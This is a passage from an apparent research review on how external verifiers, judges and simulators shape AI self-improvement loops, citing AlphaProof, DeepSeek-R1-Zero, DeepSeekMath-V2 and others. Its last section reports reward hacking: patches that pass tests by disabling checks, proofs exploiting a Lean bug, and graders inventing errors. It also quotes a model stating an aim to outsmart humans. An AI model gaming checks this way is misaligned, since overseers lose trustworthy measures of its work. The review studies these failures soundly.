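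These results also depend on the starting scores. If Qwen's gains were measured from the 68.8% it reached with the Latin filler, they would shrink to 9.7 points with true rewards and 2.0 with random ones. The overlap would still be 7.4 points, but changing the model after the reward would reduce the gain by 5.8 points instead of adding 13.6. Changing the model also changes its training data, including any leaked test problems, so an effect attributed to the model could have several causes.

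On problems that no model has memorised, the interaction can have the opposite sign. If random rewards help neither model and true rewards help the stronger model more than the weaker one, some of the gain appears only when the strong model is trained with true rewards. In the extreme case, a strong model gains nothing from random rewards and a weak one gains nothing from true rewards, so the entire gain is attributed to whichever factor changes second.

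## What built systems show about proof checkers, games, tests and simulators

The experiments described so far trained fairly small models, mostly for a few hundred steps. The best-known systems that learned from an external verifier trained for much longer, so they better show what such training can achieve. They are less useful for working out how much of the improvement came from the verifier, because developers seldom repeat a weeks-long run with a different one. But their published descriptions do show what people, the verifier and the model each supplied.

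| System | People supplied | The checker supplied | The model supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game and the learning method | Legal moves, the resulting position and the winner | The moves of both players |
| AlphaProof | Worked proofs, a million problems and a library of theorems | The result of every proof step and a verdict on the whole proof | The choice of steps and an estimate of how many remain |
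| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Text for the base model, questions, answers and code tests | A verdict on the final answer and its format | All the reasoning before the answer |
| Agents in simulated worlds | The simulator and its definition of success | The consequences of each action and a score | The actions |

### Board games

AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in 2018, plays chess, shogi and Go. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses both to look ahead and choose a move. AlphaZero plays both sides, and at the end of the game the rules determine the winner. Training then raises the probability of the moves that the search favoured and shifts the estimate towards the actual result. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) credits this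 family of programs with superhuman play and with faster algorithms for sorting and matrix multiplication.

In a game, the rules determine the winner without error, because the task is to win under those rules. Every game can also start from the same position, so nobody has to write new problems. Few other tasks have both a check this complete and unlimited practice.

### A proof checker

Hubert and colleagues adapted the method to mathematics. Their system, AlphaProof, writes proofs in Lean. Its network has three billion parameters. It takes the facts and goals at some point in a proof and proposes tactics, which are short commands that advance the proof. It also estimates how many steps remain. Lean runs each tactic and either rejects it or returns the new facts and goals. To decide which tactic to explore next, the search picks the one with the highest value of

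Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1)

Here, s is the current state of the proof and a is a tactic. Q is higher when fewer steps seem to remain, π is the network's probability for the tactic, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c and τ are settings. The first term is larger for tactics that already look promising. The second is larger for tactics to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried.

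The reward is −1 for every step, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, only the longest part counts. A proof with two four-step parts scores −4, while one with parts of one and seven steps scores −7, although both have eight steps. This encourages the network to divide problems evenly, a preference that came from the designers, not from Lean.

The network learns to predict the tactics in proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. As in plain rejection sampling, it does not learn from failed attempts. A scheduling program prioritises problems that the network solves on some attempts but not others, where Lean's verdict is also most informative.

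People supplied a great deal of the training material. The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's main library. These steps also made up a tenth of the data throughout reinforcement learning. The developers collected about a million problems in ordinary language, and experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand. A version of Google's Gemini model, trained partly on these translations, turned the million problems into about 80 million formal statements.

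The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning), compared with 80,000 for the reinforcement learning and 10 for learning from the human proofs. Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems. Mistranslated statements were still useful for training, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them like any others.

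The earlier estimate of three bits per accepted solution assumed a single yes or no at the end, but AlphaProof gets a result from Lean after every tactic. Some tactics, such as `linarith` for linear arithmetic, automate a lot of reasoning, and AlphaProof can also use any theorem in the Mathlib library. Part of a finished proof therefore comes from Lean's programmers and from the mathematicians whose results are in Mathlib.

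The following scores, in percent, are for problems that the developers kept out of training.

| Computing per problem | School competitions (miniF2F) | Olympiad problems | Undergraduate competition (Putnam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 TPU-days of further training | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 TPU-days of further training | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

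AlphaProof trained further on hundreds of thousands of variants of each target problem. Gemini wrote the variants, and Lean checked AlphaProof's proofs. On the olympiad problems, 360 times as much search raised the score by 10.5 points, and the longest further training raised it by another 14.6.

Hubert and colleagues also compared versions of the network from different stages of training. Limited to 300 search steps, the final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems. Earlier versions solved fewer, even with far more search. Lean was the same throughout, so the difference came from what the network had learned. But none of these comparisons replaced Lean with another judge, so they don't show how much AlphaProof would have learned from a majority vote or a model grader.

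### Answer keys and code tests

DeepSeek-R1-Zero got much less feedback from its checker. Its reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had followed the required format, so nothing checked its reasoning (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). The developers gave the model no worked solutions at this stage because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it tried. During training, its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches.

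R1-Zero therefore did not rise to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME by copying solutions supplied for this training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%, so even after extensive training with an external verifier, combining the model's own answers still added 8.8 points. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the training run took about 198 hours on 512 H800 processors, or roughly 100,000 processor-hours.

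The developers also influenced the result during the run. After 8,200 of the 10,400 steps, they doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The checker's standard stayed the same, so some of the improvement at that point depended on a computing decision separate from both the checker and the model.

Much of the final result also depended on the starting model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, includes DeepSeek's comparison of two ways to train a model with 32 billion parameters. The same kind of large-scale reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, while training on 800,000 samples associated with the finished DeepSeek-R1 brought it to 72.6%. A good checker therefore didn't make up for a weaker starting model. The second method still benefited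 from checkers through R1's text, because R1 had learned from answer keys and tests.

R1-Zero gained 62 points, far more than the 10.2 points that Shao and colleagues obtained on the same test by rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Better formatting or a habit that happens to help is therefore unlikely to explain most of R1-Zero's gain. But the two models differ too much to subtract one gain from the other, and the right figure to subtract could only come from training DeepSeek's own base model with random rewards.

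R1-Zero improved much less on tasks that its checker didn't cover. The finished R1 also trained on written examples and, in its last stage, with learned preference rewards.

| Test (scores in percent) | R1-Zero | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6 | 83.3 |
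| AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred answers | 24.7 | 87.6 |

The added training hardly changed the score on AIME, a mathematics test, but more than tripled the score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers are preferred. In the last stage alone, AlpacaEval rose from 62.1% to 87.6% and AIME from 78.1% to 79.8%. Learned judges can therefore produce large measured gains on tasks that have no answer key. But AlpacaEval also uses a model as its judge, and that model may share some of the reward model's preferences.

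### Simulators

A simulator resembles a game, except that it usually represents a real task. A robot simulator contains its engineers' estimates of friction, weight and sensor error, and a model can learn movements that work only if those estimates are right. The gap is the difference between the model's success rates in simulation and on the real task, so a trained arm that picks up 90% of objects in simulation and 60% on a real table has a gap of 30 points. More rounds of training against the same simulator could raise the success rate in simulation while leaving the real one unchanged or lowering it, as with the biased verifier in the linear model.

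Many published loops that use simulators avoid this problem because their systems are also tested in the simulator. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, count ten loops in simulated environments such as ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. These systems are judged by their scores inside the simulation, so the results are weak evidence of how they would do in a real house or shop. Tan and colleagues found no loops in engineering design, where a simulation stands for a physical structure or circuit.

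For robots that handle objects, they found one loop. They give 12.8% as the best published score on the real-world part of the RoboDojo test. This shows that the real task is hard, but it doesn't measure the gap between simulation and the real world, because there is no matching simulation score for the same system.

Built systems suggest that developers should start in simulation, move to a small physical test and use the full instrument last, with a check before each move. Discarding a bad attempt in simulation wastes only computing time, while a bad attempt on real equipment can use up a sample or break a robot. Even a carefully built simulator leaves out some situations. When a real failure can't be reproduced in simulation, more training there won't help until someone corrects the simulator.

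### Checking for training and checking for acceptance

Developers can use a checker's verdicts to train a model or to decide whether to accept a finished result. AlphaProof used Lean for both. During training, the network's parameters were updated using proofs that Lean accepted. The standard Lean program then checked each finished proof as a complete file, and a further command confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three usual axioms. The axiom check mattered because the training environment used private axioms for convenience. One temporarily closes unfinished goals so that the search can work on one goal at a time, and a finished proof must not depend on it.

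At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof also used Lean to choose between possible answers. Experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some problems required finding an answer as well as proving it, and Gemini generated 500 candidates for each of these. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for the first problem, 98% for the second and 7% for the sixth, which narrowed the search without changing any parameters. It then solved all three problems after two to three days of further training on variants of each, which updated its parameters based on Lean's verdicts. Together with a solution from a separate geometry program, this earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score.

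AI systems produced very large Lean proofs in 2026. Lean's acceptance of such a proof establishes that the theorem follows from the axioms. It would establish the same thing if a person had written the proof, or if the model had never trained with a proof checker. Acceptance is therefore strong evidence for the theorem, but it doesn't show where the model's ability came from. Finding that out would require knowing how the developers trained the model.

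A proof that Lean accepts is also useful only if the formal statement matches the intended problem. Hubert and colleagues had to correct the public miniF2F problems because some were false as written and others had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean would accept a valid but worthless proof of a problem that contains them.

A checker can also help improve a system without any change to the model's parameters. Tan and colleagues tested this with their own system, MetaRSI-v1, and the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The model proposed all the changes, and tests and answer keys supplied the only outside signal. With the same budget for each method, editing the prompts, memory and tools around the model raised its average score on four benchmarks by 6.6 points, training its parameters raised it by 3.9, and a planned combination of methods raised it by 10.9.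 The researchers measured the final scores on separate problems that they used only once, after all the changes. The training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so this result doesn't show that editing prompts would beat a training run like R1-Zero's.

Tan and colleagues conclude from such loops that "no loop creates capability" and that every gain comes from outside. They count a verifier's verdict as outside information. AlphaProof fits their conclusion only if outside information includes a proof checker's reliable computation as well as new facts about the world.

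### Where developers have built improvement loops

To see whether self-improvement generally requires easy checking, Tan and colleagues counted self-improving systems published between 2022 and August 2026. They found 45 systems, which made 55 loops across 22 fields because some systems count in more than one field. They ranked the fields by how people check practical work in them, from automatic tests to expert judgement.

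| How people check practical work | Fields | Loops | Average model capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests or exact answers | 9 | 41 | 91.6% |
| Simulation | 2 | 10 | 55.0% |
| Reproducing a reported result | 2 | 2 | 58.6% |
| Carrying out a procedure with an instrument | 3 | 1 | 32.6% |
| Expert judgement | 6 | 1 | 72.2% |

The first three levels contain 53 of the 55 loops. Fields at higher levels, where checking is harder, tend to have fewer loops, with a rank correlation of −0.75 between level and number of loops. Fields where models are more capable tend to have more loops. Capability here is the best published model score on a test in the field, and its correlation with the number of loops is +0.64 across the 17 of 22 fields that have such a score.

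Fields with cheap checks also tend to have capable models, so the researchers used partial correlations to separate the two. With N for the number of loops, R for the level of checking and C for capability, the formula is

r(N, R | C) = (r_NR − r_NC · r_RC) / √((1 − r_NC²)(1 − r_RC²))

Across the 17 fields, loops correlate with checking at −0.77 and with capability at +0.64, while checking and capability correlate at −0.51. After controlling for capability, the correlation between checking and loops is −0.67, which is statistically significant (p = 0.005). After controlling for checking, the correlation between capability and loops is +0.45, which is not significant (p = 0.08). Tan and colleagues conclude that verification, not capability, sets the frontier for self-improvement.

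Seventeen fields are too few to support such a sharp contrast. Rough 95% intervals run from −0.88 to −0.26 for checking and from −0.06 to +0.77 for capability, so capability could matter about as much. In the six fields with both automatic checks and a capability score, capability and loops correlate at about +0.79, so capability may matter a good deal once checking is automatic, but six fields are very few.

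The capability scores also come from different kinds of test and from models of different ages. For history, health, philosophy and economics, the scores are from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answering multiple-choice questions. Most fields with automatic tests have scores from much newer models. Newer models would probably score higher on the multiple-choice questions, which would weaken the link between capability and loops. Testing practical work in those four fields instead would probably lower their scores and strengthen the link.

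The survey by Chen and colleagues ranks proof checkers highest, followed by tests, learned judges and a model's own confidence. It focuses on the strength of improvement rather than the number of loops. Its main examples of strong improvement are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use language models to search for better programs and score every candidate automatically. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions, and Google used AlphaEvolve's programs in its computing infrastructure. These successes show that automatic scoring is valuable for finding good programs, which is a different task from training a better model.

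More direct evidence in the survey comes from Mirror Loop, an experiment in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and one outside check in the third round made the revisions more substantial again. This only partly supports the ranking, because a model with a good answer should also stop changing it. One person classified all the papers in the survey, and about one in seven of the papers added in a second search were off topic.

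### Why a missing loop is weak evidence

The number of loops in a field partly reflects convenience and research fashion, because developers choose where to build them and fields with free automatic checks are an obvious place to start. Even among the nine fields with automatic checks, the number ranges from one to nine.

The rules of the census strengthen this effect. Tan and colleagues include a system only if it reports a number on a named benchmark, which is easiest where results already take little effort to check. A loop that improved historical writing, as judged by a few experts, might not qualify. The rules also leave out training methods that aren't part of a deployed self-improving agent. AlphaZero, AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1-Zero are missing from the list.

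The census grew from 22 to 55 loops in August 2026, and none of the 33 new ones came from a field that relies on instruments or expert judgement for its checks. However, the researchers had to add four fields to hold many of the new systems. They included those fields because they contained loops, and all four had checks that took few resources, so the result is not fully independent confirmation.

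The researchers also assigned the levels themselves, using a stated rule based on how the result of the main test of practical work in each field is decided. The rule leaves room for judgement. They placed materials science among the fields that need instruments because its practical work is making materials, although a computer can calculate whether a material should be stable. Each loop also takes the level of its field, even if the loop itself uses a different kind of check. MOSS, a programming system, counts among the loops with automatic tests, although it improves against a grading rubric with no answer key. The one loop in law is counted under expert judgement even though its task, classifying charges, has exact answers.

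A field may have no loops only because nobody has built a checker for it yet. Lean, for example, couldn't check most of AlphaProof's problems until experts and a language model had translated them into its formal language. Whether people could do something similar for history or medicine depends on how much of the work in those fields they can reduce to questions with definite answers, and counting existing loops doesn't measure that.

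## When a model also writes the tasks, tests or simulator

AlphaProof used a language model to translate problems into Lean and to write variants of them for practice, while Lean stayed the same. A model can take over much more of the training loop by setting the problems, writing the tests, grading the answers or simulating the environment in which an agent acts. Even when the verifier is external, the model can control nearly everything else, including which problems reach the verifier. How external a loop is therefore depends on which parts come from outside the model and whether those parts stay fixed.

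### Problems that the model sets for itself

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained models on programming problems that the models set for themselves. Each problem has a program, an input and an output. The model writes the program and the input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model then has to supply a missing part: the output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits a set of examples. In the last case, the model sees only half of the examples, and Python tests its program on all of them.

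Suppose the model proposes the faulty program from the first section, which sorts a list and takes the second-to-last item, with the input [5, 5, 4]. Python returns 5, which is the right answer because the task is to state what the program returns, regardless of what it was meant to do. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice.

The model also earns a reward for setting problems. If s is the share of its own attempts that solve a problem, the reward is

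r_propose = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

With eight attempts, the formula gives 0.875 for a problem solved once, 0.5 for one solved four times, and 0 for one solved every time or never. The value is therefore highest for problems the model can barely solve, although a yes-or-no verdict is most informative when half the attempts succeed.

Scores rose on mathematics and programming tests that people had written. They are averages in percent, before and after training.

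| Starting model | Mathematics | Programming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5 → 38.4 | 52.0 → 55.2 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 23.9 → 39.1 | 56.6 → 61.6 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.4 → 6.8 | 28.5 → 31.6 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The best score, 50.4, is 1.8 points higher than that of the strongest competing model, which was trained on 57,000 mathematics problems collected by people. But that model started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, and training on self-set problems from the same starting point led to a score of 46.8, 1.8 points lower than the competing model's. On Llama3.1-8B, too, a method that used human problems gained more, 4.5 points compared with 3.2 for self-set problems. Self-set problems were a fairly good substitute for human ones, but these results don't show that they were better. Some of the Qwen gains in mathematics may also come from recall of test problems.

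Training the model to write better problems added little. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve problems but only prompted it to write them, it scored 45.4, achieving 80% of the full gain. People still supplied the three problem types, the prompts, the reward formula and one starting program, which returns its input. People had also written much of the code the base model learned from.

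The remaining outside signal during training is Python's execution of the programs. Like a proof checker, Python computes reliably but adds no new facts. It doesn't check the reasoning that led to an answer. The Llama version once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and a reward based on the final answer would not discourage such text.

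### Tasks that come with their own tests

Most useful work can't be reduced to predicting what a program returns, so someone has to write a test for it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, measured how well AI agents can write both a task and its test. Each agent received a task from an existing benchmark and records of six attempts at it by a target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It then had 45 minutes to write a new task in the same format, with a working environment and a verifier. The 24 original tasks covered software, scientific computing and office work. The score for each new task is

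score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if the task has a serious defect, such as a verifier that never checks the result, or if it only changes the names and numbers in the original task. Difficulty is 1 if the target model solves the task in one to four of six attempts, and 0 otherwise. Quality depends on how many of the situations that tested the target model in the original task also arise in the new one, and three out of five is enough for full marks.

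The five agents scored between 0.097 and 0.184 out of 1, mainly because only 14.6% to 25.0% of their tasks had a suitable difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was writing tasks for itself, had the largest share of suitable tasks but the lowest score. Only 5 of its 12 suitable tasks passed the gate, according to Luo and colleagues because it stayed too close to the originals. Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 with 180 minutes, but that run also used a higher reasoning setting, so the extra time may not explain the whole increase. At 45 minutes, a usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, depending on the agent.

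The agents often tried wrong answers on their verifiers. But the records of all five include cases where the agent never checked that its verifier enforced its stated requirements. The same verifier decides whether the target model has solved the new task, so its errors also distort the measure of difficulty. If the target model fails all six attempts but a lax verifier accepts two, an impossible task appears to have the ideal difficulty, and a model trained on it could learn to exploit the verifier's errors.

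The main protection against this is the gate, which another model, Claude Opus 5, judges under fixed instructions. The other outside signals are the original tasks, which were made by humans, and the target model's runs. Luo and colleagues didn't train any model on the accepted tasks, so the benchmark measures whether agents can meet a data team's standards, not how much a model would learn from those tasks.

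### Graders that train alongside the model

A code interpreter cannot check a mathematical proof written in ordinary language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to grade proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample. If the mathematicians gave a proof the score s and the grader gave it s′, the grader's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.

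A grader rewarded for scoring proofs correctly can earn that reward on a flawed proof while citing errors that don't exist. To prevent this, the researchers asked mathematicians to score the grader's explanations as well. They trained a second grader on those scores and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second's score. The average quality of the explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the second grader produced these figures, so part of the rise may come from the first grader learning to write explanations that the second scores highly.

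The model that writes the proofs must also assess them, and its reward for a properly formatted answer is

R = 0.76 · R_proof + 0.24 · R_self

R_proof is the grader's score for the proof. R_self is high when the model's own assessment matches that score and points to real errors. For a worthless proof, the model earns 0 if it claims the proof is perfect and 0.24 if it accurately describes what is wrong.

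As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the researchers retrained the grader on newer proofs in each round. Mathematicians labelled these proofs at first, but models did all the labelling in the last two rounds. To label a proof, the grader analysed it several times, and the second grader checked any errors it reported. The proof scored 1 if no analysis found a real error. Otherwise, it received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported.

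Repeated analysis works well against random oversights. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of ten independent analyses will find it 89% of the time. But if all ten share a blind spot, they will all miss the flaw. Shao, Luo and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement but don't give the rate of agreement. Since the last two rounds added no human labels, the closed-loop proof implies that whatever the grader gained from the automatic labels in those rounds came from more computation on information already in the models.

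Human experts assessed the final proofs, providing a check from outside the loop. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It used a great deal of computing, starting with a pool of 64 candidate proofs for each problem, analysing each proof 64 times and revising the best for up to 16 rounds. These results are good evidence that the grader's standard still matched mathematicians' on contest problems. They don't show whether a grader that stopped training earlier would have done as well.

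In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the judge is linked less directly to outside checks. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compares pairs of its own answers using written rubrics, some of which are meant to prevent reward hacking. The developers keep updating the judge with attempts the model makes while training on mathematics, code and other tasks with definite checks.

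The remaining outside signals are the checked tasks, the rubrics and the human preference data that helped train the judge initially. The checked tasks can correct the judge's errors on calculations, but they can't show which of two poems is better. In July 2025, the finished model ranked fifth on LMSYS Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, based on more than 3,000 user votes. This suggests that the judge did not greatly harm open-ended answers, but the ranking covers the whole model, so it can't isolate the judge's contribution.

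### A judge that loses its standard

Human scores or checked tasks limited how much these two graders could change. Li and colleagues describe a judge that had no such limit. It decided whether responses met requirements such as being concise or following a given format. In one version of the training, it received no list of requirements and had to infer them from the conversation. The researchers then trained it repeatedly on its own earlier outputs.

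The responses stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them after each round and eventually rejected nearly all. Its criticisms looked plausible in every round, so someone reading individual verdicts could easily have missed the problem, but comparing verdicts across rounds revealed it.

Li and colleagues report this from ongoing work and give neither the acceptance rates nor the number of rounds. The experiment shows that a judge can drift this way, but not how often or how quickly. The closed-loop proof doesn't predict the direction of the drift, since it is equally consistent with a judge that comes to accept everything.

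Inconsistent verdicts may do less damage than a moving standard. In separate work, Li and colleagues had a judge score 1,000 responses 16 times each against explicit rubrics. The 16 verdicts agreed on every rubric for only 24% of the responses, yet reinforcement learning with this judge produced a model that did well on unfamiliar tasks. They argue that random disagreements cancel out over many updates, as the random errors in majority votes did.

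Some developers change the standard deliberately. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes systems that train a rubric writer together with the model or in alternation with the judge. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a model reads reports of successful and failed runs and is instructed to write new criteria that would distinguish them. The new standard is therefore only as external as the original decision about which runs succeeded.

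*Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward against counterexamples before use, accepts a repair only after retesting it on the accumulated cases, and then freezes the reward while it is in use. Freezing prevents drift, but it also preserves any mistake that the counterexamples missed, just as the fixed verifier in the linear model preserved its bias.

### A model that plays the environment

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, replaced the environment with a language model in a system called DreamGym. The agent chooses an action, such as clicking a button in an online shop. A model based on Llama-3.1-8B then reasons about the consequences, describes the next page and decides at the end whether the agent has succeeded. To keep its responses consistent, it looks up similar steps from earlier runs. It also writes new variations of tasks, preferring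 those on which the agent succeeds about half the time.

The researchers compared this with training in the original WebShop, ALFWorld and WebArena benchmark programs. WebArena runs working copies of websites such as forums and shops. They trained three agent models with each of two algorithms. The table shows the average of the six success rates, in percent.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
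|---|---|---|---|
| Original program, 80,000 steps | 64.2 | 69.5 | 6.4 |
| Simulator model only | 62.5 | 63.9 | 11.8 |
| Simulator model, then 5,000 steps in the original | 70.2 | 70.9 | 12.2 |

The second row lists no real data for the agent, but the simulator model had learned from recorded runs in the original programs. For WebShop there were 3,600 runs, including 1,600 by people. At about ten steps each, they contain some 36,000 steps, nearly half as many as the ordinary training used. These recordings were the main outside signal. A simulator trained on only 10,000 recorded steps could train an agent to succeed more than half the time on WebShop, whereas directly imitating 20,000 recorded steps gave a success rate of about 33%.

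The simulator's advantage on WebArena is small in absolute terms, at about 19 successes against 11 on a test of 165 tasks. Training in the original environment was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers could run only four servers and WebArena's own checker misjudged some attempts.

Returning to the original program for the final 5,000 steps still raised the score in all 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld, by 7.4 points on average. Some of the gain could be due to the additional training itself, but the result suggests that the simulator had left something out.

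Chen, Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much an agent improves in the original environment:

real gain ≥ simulated gain − update penalty − 2 · [ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γ · R_max · ε_P/(1 − γ)²]

Here ε_R and ε_P are the simulator's largest errors in predicting rewards and next states, R_max is the largest reward, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The update penalty grows with how much one round of training can change the agent. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and both errors at 0.01, the last term is 3.8. An agent in DreamGym can earn at most 1 per task, so even with errors this small the formula does not guarantee any improvement. The measured scores are much better evidence that the method works.

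The developers of Kimi K2 also used a simulator, in their case to produce examples of tool use. They collected more than 3,000 real tools and had models invent over 20,000 others. The simulator responded to an agent's requests, and a model judge kept the successful runs. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* says the developers added real code execution and test suites for programming, where accuracy mattered more.

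### Who supplied each part

These systems rely on different kinds of external checks, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. In Absolute Zero, the model chooses the questions but can't change how Python computes the answers. In DeepSeekMath-V2, people wrote the contest problems, but the grader keeps changing. Of the self-improving systems that Tan and colleagues counted, 69% used a target that a machine could check at no cost.

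| System | Who made the tasks | What checks the answers | Where the standard comes from | Can the checker change during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Absolute Zero | The model, within three types chosen by people | Python | What the program returns | No |
| Luo and colleagues, AutoDataBench | An agent, starting from existing tasks | A verifier that the agent writes | The agent, within rules that a fixed model applies | No training takes place |
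| Shao, Luo and colleagues, DeepSeekMath-V2 | Contest organisers | A trained grader, with a second grader checking it | Human rubrics and scores, with labels from models in the last two rounds | Yes, in every round |
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, open-ended tasks | People and models | The model itself | Rubrics, preference data and the model's own priorities | Yes, continuously, using results from checked tasks |
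| Chen, Zhao and colleagues, DreamGym | Benchmark authors, with variations by the simulator model | The simulator model | Recorded runs in the original programs | Partly, as it consults a growing store of runs |
| Li and colleagues, drifting judge | Fixed set of responses to judge | The judge | Requirements that the judge infers | Yes, by training on its own outputs |

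## Passing the check without doing the task

An external verifier can run its tests correctly and still accept work that doesn't do what the verifier's makers wanted, as when the three tests passed the program that crashes on [7]. Training can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to look for and exploit gaps between the tests and the intended task, because this is often easier than solving the problem.

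### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

The corrections to miniF2F showed that Lean can accept a proof of a misstated problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such misstatements in five widely used collections of Lean problems.

Some mismatches make a problem impossible. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. The equation a − b + b = a is therefore false for some natural numbers. When a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 3. Other mismatches make a problem too easy. One translation kept an inequality but dropped the question of when its two sides are equal. The AI system Aristotle solved a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős in a weaker form than he had intended, and nobody noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

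Automatic checks on 13 published versions of the collections, with about 10,000 problems in total, produced 4,833 warnings. Lean confirmed the fault in 398 cases. Half of the confirmed faults came from one collection that had declared statements as axioms, which lets a prover cite a statement as its own proof. The versions overlap, so these counts don't give the share of faulty problems. The researchers corrected 20 statements with confirmed faults. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected statements, respectively.

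A misstated theorem probably does less harm in training than in use, where a person may take the proof as an answer to the original question. Training on a proof of the wrong theorem still reinforces valid reasoning, and attempts at an unprovable theorem are mostly just wasted. Faults in the software around Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step of a proof, are worse for training. In versions of Lean before 4.20, a bug let one command report success even though the kernel had not checked a proof, and at least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. A training run that rewarded such proofs would teach a model to use the bug.

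### Wrong patches that pass their tests

Unlike a proof, which covers every case its theorem mentions, tests cover only the inputs someone chose. Much of the evidence on how often incorrect code passes its tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in open-source Python projects. An AI system writes a patch (a change to the code), and the patch counts as a fix if it passes the project's own tests.

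Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three AI systems. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When the researchers ran all the project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to find differences between each patch and the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so they studied 77 of these patches by hand and found 28.6% of them definitely wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. In one case, a program running under a particular setting wrongly reported that coordinates were imaginary. The developers corrected the condition that triggered the error, but the AI system's patch turned off the check under that setting,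 even for coordinates that really were imaginary.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) later ran stricter tests on patches from 30 leading systems. The tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had passed, and the best system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Stricter tests can also reject good patches. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks, because those tests required particular details of the developers' fix.

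Human reviewers reject even more patches. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of such projects review 296 patches by AI models from 2024 and 2025. It found that they would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human fixes that the projects had accepted. Some of their objections concerned style, so the result doesn't estimate how many patches fail to work.

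Tests also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, are faulty. In 9.4% of the tasks, software engineers judged the main fault to be tests that check too little. Most of the other faults, such as tests for details the task never mentioned, make correct solutions fail.

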